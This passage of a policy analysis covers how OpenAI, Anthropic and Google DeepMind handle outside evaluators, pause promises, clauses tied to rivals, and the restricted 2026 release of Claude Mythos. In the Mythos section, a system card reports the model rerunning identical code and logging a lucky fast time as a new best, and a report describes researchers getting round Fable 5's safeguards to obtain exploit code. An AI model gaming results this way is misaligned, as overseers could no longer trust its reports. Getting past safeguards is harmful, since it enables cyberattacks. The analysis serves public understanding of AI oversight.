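| People and time | Six METR employees, with office space and company hardware | Short pilots: six people from Apollo for four months, Transluce for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | A limited topic for each group, such as one large training run for METR |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, data, records and staff; no internal Slack messages |
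| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings; METR can challenge redactions in public | Varies. Apollo publishes two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main job Amodei had in mind. METR had asked for a broader study than it got.

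Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed accused it of retreating from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what evaluators needed, though his dismissal may have made him judge the company more harshly. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for such work, that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

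Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker than its agreement with METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI's short pilots did not meet this standard, and Anthropic had not yet had time to show that it would.

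When OpenAI announced its programme, it said the programme fulfilled the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord's wording is looser than Altman's, so OpenAI could claim to have met the accord without having kept his pledge. Anthropic cited both its September commitment and the accord in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The government probably extended the promise to more companies, but it may also have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

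OpenAI signed its own agreement with METR a month after Anthropic's became public, but it did not fully match Anthropic's. Anthropic's example therefore led to a quick promise and, so far, a partial imitation. A month may be too short for recruits or customers to make a difference. Amodei has not relied on them alone. From the start, he wanted governments to make rivals follow, and in November he included embedded evaluators among the measures he proposed for legislation.

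### Calvin's charges and Amodei's reply

In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought the company's first attempts to explain itself made matters worse. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, responded with nine charges against the company. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei replied at length on 21 October, two days after Calvin complained that Anthropic was still avoiding the heart of the issue. The table groups the charges by subject and takes Amodei's answers from Mowshowitz.

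| Subject | Calvin's charges | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A team designing its own chips; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude "leading" 26 per cent of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing power to accelerate AI research | Ordinary business that predates his call to slow down |
| Safety framework | Dropping unilateral commitments to slow or stop; adding a weaker framework with no binding rules on internal use | The company needed the flexibility |
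| Politics | The draft bill; a letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration for Claude's attacks on outsiders; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he took responsibility |

Amodei responded that many of the things Calvin criticised follow from the race to the top, because Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to influence others. He then listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a high commercial cost. They included the four-month restriction of Claude Mythos, support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and a June essay calling for governments to have the power to block model releases. Anthropic had also adopted biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through other countries, and backed export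 controls on chips despite objections from partners it depends on.

These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety before revenue, and Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly, but they are much weaker evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's example. Amodei wrote that competitors sometimes win business by advertising that their models are more permissive in biology. If they adapted their sales pitch to Anthropic's refusals, that is a small case of exploitation. Amodei also believed that Anthropic was still the only frontier company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI was withdrawing its support for export controls. SB 53 did affect rivals, but it was a law they had to obey.

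Another weakness in Amodei's defence is that it could justify almost any investment in speed as a way to stay in front. If $500 billion of computing power gives Anthropic more influence, so would $1 trillion. He acknowledges the tension but gives no rule for deciding when the harm from extra acceleration outweighs the benefit of extra influence.

### Racing towards an inadequate standard

Mowshowitz thinks the downside is already too great. He argues that Anthropic races to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and draws its rivals into both races. In his view, that is worthwhile only if the standard at the top is high enough to make superintelligence safe, and he considers Anthropic's standard badly inadequate.

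Some invented numbers show what the two men disagree about. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10 per cent if Anthropic stayed out of the race, and Anthropic raises it to 15 per cent by joining and speeding everyone up. If every developer then adopts Anthropic's practices and they prevent half of the catastrophes, the chance falls to 7.5 per cent, which is lower than if Anthropic had stayed out. If the practices prevent only a tenth, the chance falls to 13.5 per cent, and the world would have been safer without Anthropic. The practices have to prevent a third of the catastrophes to make up for the acceleration, and more than that if some rivals don't adopt them.

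Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices about safeguards, training and pace. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, but he doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones. Past cases of rivals copying Anthropic can't show which of them is right, because rivals might adopt all of Anthropic's practices and still be unable to control what they build.

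Mowshowitz also draws on Amodei's footnote to argue that if a company can lead a race to the top from second place, or from a tie for first, Anthropic could accept a slower pace and keep some of its influence. The footnote is hard to reconcile with the remark on Calvin's list about second place. We don't know how much influence a follower has, but OpenAI offered a small test in November 2026, when Anthropic was arguably ahead of it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time, proposed using them to measure the pace of development, and asked other companies to publish theirs.

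## Promises to stop, and the clauses that release a developer when rivals go on

Anthropic did not announce its 2022 decision to hold back Claude, so OpenAI could not take it into account. When a developer publishes a promise to stop, rivals know when it will stop and can stop too, with less fear that it is secretly racing ahead. But careless rivals also learn when they will have a chance to overtake it. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a careful competitor finish first, and in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. By spring 2026 OpenAI had left its promise out of its new principles and Anthropic had dropped its own. By then, both companies and Google DeepMind had policies under which a rival's carelessness could justify going ahead.

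### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

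In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a follower cuts its precautions because it doesn't want to lose, so a follower that would rather help the leader lets the leader be more careful. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects were careful enough and how close they were to AGI, so a leader could hardly count on its help. OpenAI also wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, so it was promising both to try to lead and to give way if a careful rival got close to AGI first.

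In its 2023 essay on AGI, OpenAI cited the clause, along with a cap on its shareholders' returns, as a way of aligning its incentives with a good outcome. Three years later it published new principles without the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. The Charter was still online in June 2026 with the clause in it, so OpenAI may never have formally withdrawn it. A blog post Altman published the same month as the new principles suggests one reason for the change. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people behave madly, and said the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring. On this view, helping a single project finish first would be a mistake even if the project were careful.

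The change came when the trigger was starting to look less remote. In early May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave AI about a 60 per cent chance of achieving recursive self-improvement (designing and training its own successors) by the end of 2028, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Recursive self-improvement is not quite the same as AGI, and the end of 2028 was more than two years away. But if OpenAI had kept the promise and taken such forecasts seriously, it might soon have had to decide whether Anthropic was a project it should help.

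### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) based its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It classed its models at the time as ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. Each level had its own safeguards for storing a model's weights and deploying the model.

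Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet comply with the safeguards for their level. It also promised to define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model.

In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out using other companies' models as an excuse for weaker safeguards. It would measure risk against a world without other advanced AI, where an attacker had search engines and textbooks. If a rival released a chatbot that could help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would still need ASL-3 safeguards for an equally dangerous model of its own, even though the attacker could use the rival's. Anthropic said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

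By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready:

1. Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network.
2. If those were inadequate, it would replace the model with a weaker one, and it would delete the weights if it could not secure them.
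3. It would pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

Anthropic expected to need the second step only rarely. The third step depended only on security against theft, so Anthropic could resume training before it finished the safeguards against misuse.

The company activated ASL-3 safeguards that same month. In a later post, Anthropic (2026) said that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost, and did not mention any pause. It also said the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers for dangerous content. The promise to pause therefore seems to have worked mainly as a deadline for putting safeguards in place.

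### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for careless rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

A section called "Marginal risk" then gives OpenAI a way to lower its requirements. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

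- it judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The clause is broader than OpenAI's announcement suggested. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions only a rival releasing a dangerous system, but under the framework itself, a rival only has to have developed one.

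Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards for each launch are sufficient, and it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. If that baseline rises, the group could accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. The framework also leaves "sufficient" rather open, and a forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify a level of assurance.

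Google DeepMind's normal test includes a comparison with rivals. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company may release a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability for misuse if safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. One consideration is what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If similar models have few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. For the security of a model's weights, matching the protection that others give to similar models may be enough.

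Google DeepMind does not have to meet any stated standard in confirming a rival's failings, announce that it has taken them into account, or remain more protective than the rival. In a February 2025 post, it called security a "collective-action problem" because one company's protections are worth much less to society if others do not adopt them (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, repeats that the company's safeguards will work for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

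### Anthropic's new policy in February 2026

Anthropic went further than adding an exception and dropped its unilateral promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It separated what it would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the demanding standards for future models into the second group and said it could not commit to following them alone.

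Anthropic replaced it with three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
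| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

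The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although a reckless rival close behind is what most people have in mind when they worry about a race. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation, because the second commitment applies only if *every* relevant competitor is careful.

Anthropic does not say how many months make a lead significant. Suppose it is four months ahead and considers anything over two months significant. If it pauses and its rivals keep up their pace, it is free to resume after about two months, whether or not it has made the model safe. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the commitment could seldom produce a long pause.

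Uncertainty about rivals also has opposite effects at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it lowers its requirements, so it stays bound when in doubt. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so it may go on when in doubt. Doubt will be common because AI companies keep much of their work secret.

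Anthropic did add some procedural checks. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it judges that the industry's overall risk is high and defends going ahead partly by arguing that rivals pose the same risk anyway, the report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report, but if this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too.

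The accompanying post gave three reasons for the change. First, Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, and better models were available by the time it ended. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require assistance from the national security community.

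The last reason is the strongest, because a promise to wait for impossible security is a promise to stop indefinitely. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy. Rewriting the policy openly was more honest than quietly redefining the levels. But Anthropic had said in 2023 that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, and had promised to pause if it couldn't comply, so the promise was meant to cover this difficulty.

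### Whether a lone pause leaves the pace to the careless

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the others would overtake it and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the world might be less safe than if nobody had paused.

This argument relies on the step in the race model where precautions slow a developer down and only the winner's precautions determine the risk. It only requires rivals to keep going, not to cut their own precautions in response. Anthropic's worry is about rivals overtaking, and exploitation would make matters worse, so evidence that rivals have rarely exploited restraint in the past does not refute the argument.

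The argument depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a careful company's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless company's has a 30 per cent chance. If only the first company to finish matters, and the careful one would have finished first, its pause raises the risk from 10 to 30 per cent. But if both would otherwise build their models, and each could independently cause a catastrophe, the careful company's pause lowers the combined risk from 37 to 30 per cent. Anthropic writes that the risk from the whole industry is what matters, and a company that keeps going adds to that risk unless its presence makes others safer.

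OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on a different argument, which applies best to misuse. A terrorist will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so if one company leaves its model unprotected, another company's strict safeguards do little to stop him. This argument can justify releasing a model with lighter safeguards, but it is a poor reason to keep training a model that might itself escape control, because each uncontrolled model adds to the danger.

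### Objections to the clauses

The companies wrote these clauses before any rival was known to have exploited a pause. Anthropic admitted in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Preparing early is sensible, since a company that rewrote its rules during a crisis would seem to be making excuses. But fear of a future rival is a better reason to add an exception for that case than to remove the general rule. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and added a clause like OpenAI's, requiring it to show that a careless rival existed before going ahead.

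Companies can also use one another's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken their own without breaking their promises. Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each protect their models at 8 out of 10, and a fourth company releases an equally capable model protected at 3. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 4, if it judged that the overall risk would barely rise, and still be more protective than the fourth company. Google DeepMind could then point to two similar models with weak safeguards when deciding whether its own release would add much risk. Anthropic could no longer say that all its competitors were careful, so its commitment to match them would lapse.

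OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer limits how far safeguards can fall, because two companies that must each be more careful than the other cannot both keep lowering them. Google DeepMind's security rule has no such limit, since two companies that match each other can both stay at a low level of security. Anthropic's 2023 footnote prevented the problem altogether by excluding other companies' models from the comparison.

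The strongest objection to these clauses is that each company decides for itself whether its rivals' actions have released it from its promise, and it would usually profit from going ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

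Anthropic's policy allows outsiders only a partial check. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The policy requires outside experts to review a risk report only if the report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These experts may publicly criticise the report's reasoning. Even a reviewer who saw everything at Anthropic would still lack necessary evidence about rival companies' safeguards and unreleased models.

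### Anthropic's statement on pausing alone

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for leading laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together, in a report, *When AI Builds Itself*. The report warned that AI might be able to improve itself recursively within two years. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one, because competitors would pull ahead and the wider safety goal would go unmet. It said a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way to verify that they had. Anthropic conceded that verification would be harder than in nuclear arms control.

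Analysts were skeptical. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, thought money and national security made a global pause practically impossible. Another analyst, Holger Mueller, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or gain time to develop its own models. Fudan University points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before its call and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after it. The releases did not contradict the report, since Anthropic had said stopping alone would achieve little. But they illustrate how little a conditional promise restricts a company until others agree to the condition.

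"Much less" is also a weaker claim than "nothing", and Anthropic evidently thought a short pause was worth something when it delayed pretraining on its own that November. By late 2026 the company also believed it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, so the commitment about a significant lead may have begun to apply. It is unclear whether Anthropic thought that commitment bound it when it delayed. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth update since February, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

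None of the three companies is publicly known to have used a specific rival's weak safeguards as a reason to lower its own requirements. Anthropic came closest with its February rewrite, but it was acting on what rivals might do. OpenAI has promised to announce any such adjustment. Anthropic's published risk reports must cover notable changes to its safeguards. If Anthropic defends going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, the reports must also explain how that comparison affected its assessment, though it may redact sensitive details. Google DeepMind can take a rival's weaker safeguards into account in any ordinary release decision, and outsiders might never find out, so the lack of known cases is less informative about Google DeepMind than about the other two.

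## Claude Mythos and four months of restricted access in 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day the policy without a promise to pause took effect, Anthropic let its staff start using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The public did not get a version of it until June. Anthropic noted in the model's system card, a technical report published with the announcement, that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. No law required it either, so Anthropic restricted the model by choice.

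### From February to July

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. The same ability can help companies repair their systems or help criminals break into them, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first.

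Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million worth of free use. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opened an early version to its staff, after a 24-hour check that the model would not damage internal systems |
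| 7 April | Anthropic announced the model and the partners' access |
| Later in April | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
| Early June | Anthropic expanded the project from about 50 organisations to about 200 |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone |
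| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned |

Amodei counts the "four months" from February, when Anthropic first had models of this class, to June. Anthropic's staff had the model for 15 weeks before the public did, and outsiders knew about the restriction for the last nine of those weeks.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explained that when Fable 5's safeguards block a cybersecurity or biology request, Claude passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Separate classifiers detect such requests, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless ones too.

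In April, Anthropic said that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself but wanted to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. The June release roughly followed that plan, so it does not look as if Anthropic dropped its restraint under pressure. But Anthropic had not said how good the safeguards had to be or when it expected to finish them. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. GPT-5.5 had already come out by then, so competition may well have hurried Anthropic, though it responded by speeding up the safeguards rather than launching without them.

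### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Three days after the launch, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Willison was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute that evening, and according to his log in *13th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), the model answered at 6.57 p.m. California time and was unavailable by 6.59.

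The best account of the cause is Anthropic's own, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

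Anthropic has an interest in making the bypass look minor, and the government's account is less well documented. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes the company's complaint at the time that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. The complaint was fair if Anthropic's tests were right, because the rival models stayed on sale.

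Anthropic was obeying a government order, so the suspension was not unilateral restraint. But it complicates any estimate of what Anthropic lost through its restraint. A customer who left in June may have done so because of the order, and the four months that Amodei counts as a sacrifice do not include the 18 days of the suspension.

### How much of a lead Anthropic gave up

In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei said that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Mowshowitz. He did not say how he had measured the lead. Independent tests from the same months are available for cybersecurity, at least.

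The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected one.

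GPT-5.5 also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. By then AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, that version also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before.

Ten attempts are too few to show a reliable difference between the models on the first simulation. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of 6 to 3 or wider more than a third of the time. AISI's shorter tasks did not show a clear difference either, because both models scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model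 could process. The second simulation is the best evidence that Anthropic was still ahead in May.

OpenAI therefore had a model about as good at cyberattacks as the first Mythos Preview within about two months of Anthropic's staff starting to use theirs. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it, so the gap in this field was probably shorter than two months. Anthropic may have had a longer lead in other fields. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June, at least 40 days after GPT-5.5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they went straight to the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests.

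These results suggest that Anthropic kept much of its technical lead but gave up most of the time in which it could have sold a model nobody else had. If it had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, it would have been the only seller of such a model for about three weeks at most. Instead, OpenAI had a comparable model on general sale for at least 40 days while Anthropic's was restricted.

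The nine weeks after the announcement are a better measure of Anthropic's loss than the full four months, because the company had to test the model before selling it, whatever its views on safety. If the lead was five months, nine weeks would be about two fifths of it, which fits Amodei's "significant chunk". However, only customers had to do without the lead.

Customers stayed with Anthropic, whose growth was demoralising OpenAI's staff that spring. The company sold its Opus models throughout the restriction, moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 by the time Fable 5 came out. Strong growth does not prove that the restriction did little harm to the business, because Anthropic might have grown faster with Mythos on sale. But that growth made it much easier to withhold a model than in 2022, when Anthropic had no product on the market and held back its only chatbot.

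### Whether GPT-5.5 exploited the gap

OpenAI almost certainly did not build GPT-5.5 because Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, which left far too little time to pretrain and test a frontier model. Even if OpenAI had heard about Mythos in February, when Anthropic's staff got access to it, most of the work on GPT-5.5 would already have been under way.

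OpenAI could still have changed the launch date or the number of people it admitted. No dated plan has come to light that would settle this, and nobody involved is known to have described a sudden schedule change like the one before ChatGPT. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was on general release by 13 May. OpenAI had offered its main models that way for years, so it did not need Anthropic's absence as a reason to do it again. On this evidence, GPT-5.5 overtook Mythos Preview in the market through a general release that OpenAI would have made anyway.

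OpenAI did benefit from the timing. Someone who had read about Mythos and wanted a similarly capable model in May could buy one only from OpenAI.

GPT-5.5 also shortened the head start for defenders, although OpenAI ran the model on its own machines and could block requests and ban users. Schneier mentioned an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well when the user gave it more guidance. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview thus had a few weeks in which nobody else could buy anything similar, and about half a year before a Chinese developer came close. Amodei says many companies secured their systems in that time. The thousands of flaws the model found make this plausible, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the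 fix.

### Using the model while withholding it

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview throughout the 15-week restriction, so the company still had the model's help with research. Most engineers at rival companies, who might otherwise have used the model in their own work, did not have access. Google was one of the partners, but its access was for defensive security.

Restricting a model also leaves competitors with fewer outputs to use for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a better one. Amodei does not consider distillation a major commercial threat to Anthropic, so this benefit was probably small.

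The value of the internal use depends on how much Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research, and the evidence in the system card is mixed. Technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with the model as without AI. In the first weeks, some of them credited it with major research contributions of its own. An outside partner gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key ideas, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the ideas the model found.

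Anthropic had also added internal tests to its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On this version, its models' rate of improvement had increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 in the period before Mythos Preview, depending on when the company dated the start of the speedup.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had less than doubled its overall rate of progress. It gave several reasons:

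- The faster improvement came before Mythos Preview was available to help, and the researchers responsible said that they had made the main advances without much aid from earlier models.
- When Anthropic checked the reported research contributions, they were real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea.
- Research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and a more productive researcher does not get more chips.

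The system card describes some of the model's failures. When asked to make a program run faster, Mythos Preview repeatedly reran identical code to get a faster time by chance, and recorded one such time as a new best. Only one of 18 people surveyed thought the model could already replace a junior researcher or engineer.

Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to increase about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it had seen, before overall progress doubled. If a given percentage rise in productivity always speeds up progress by the same percentage, a fourfold gain would speed up research by about 30 per cent, adding four or five weeks of progress over 15 weeks. This figure relies on staff's guesses about their own productivity, which are weak evidence, but it gives some idea of what a company can gain from a model that it isn't selling.

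The public cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic kept the details of the human advances out of the system card, though it gave outside reviewers more information. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a low estimate, since a doubling of the pace of progress would have crossed a threshold in its own policy. It admitted that it was less confident in this judgement than it had been for any earlier model. By late 2026 it believed that it had crossed the threshold, but it had better models by then, so this does not show that the estimate for Mythos Preview was wrong.

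### Whether the restriction was marketing

Anthropic's announcement of the restriction met scepticism as well as alarm. TPI Media Group observed that awe at Anthropic's technology is good for business and would make the company more attractive to investors if it sold shares, as people already expected it to. Sam Altman complained of "fear-based marketing", according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, which credits Ars Technica. Altman was selling a competing model without such a restriction, so he had a commercial reason to play down the danger.

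Others thought the restriction was justified. Willison (2026) said so on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic knew of a specific danger, whereas OpenAI had restricted GPT-2 out of a general worry about what fluent text might do. If Mythos had been released, he argued, anyone with a credit card could have used it to attack almost any software. He also called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely, but LaMDA and the first Claude had also been withheld in this way.

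AISI's tests are strong evidence that Anthropic did not invent the danger. AISI, a government body with no product to sell, found that Mythos Preview could do something no earlier model could. But the simulated networks were small and poorly defended, so the tests do not support the most frightening descriptions of the danger.

Publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the weeks of restriction that followed. The announcement made the product look impressive, and a real danger can still be good publicity. But after GPT-5.5 came out, Mythos Preview was less obviously better than its rivals, and each further week of restriction sent potential customers to OpenAI. A company interested only in attention would have had good reason to launch in May. When Anthropic did launch, it sold a version that refused many harmless requests, which is hard to explain as an attempt to profit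 from the model's reputation for power.

A shortage of computing capacity would explain the delay better than marketing. Anthropic charged partners $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it produced, once they had used up their free allowance. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* gives the corresponding prices for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as $10 and $50. Mythos Preview may have needed so much computing capacity that Anthropic could not have served millions of people with it in April. In that case, Anthropic could never have made some of the sales that Amodei counts as a sacrifice. But a company short of chips can raise its prices or limit each customer's use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, without reserving the model for people who repair software.

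The safety reason is the best supported of the three, and the other two could have made the decision easier.

### Whether OpenAI matched the restriction

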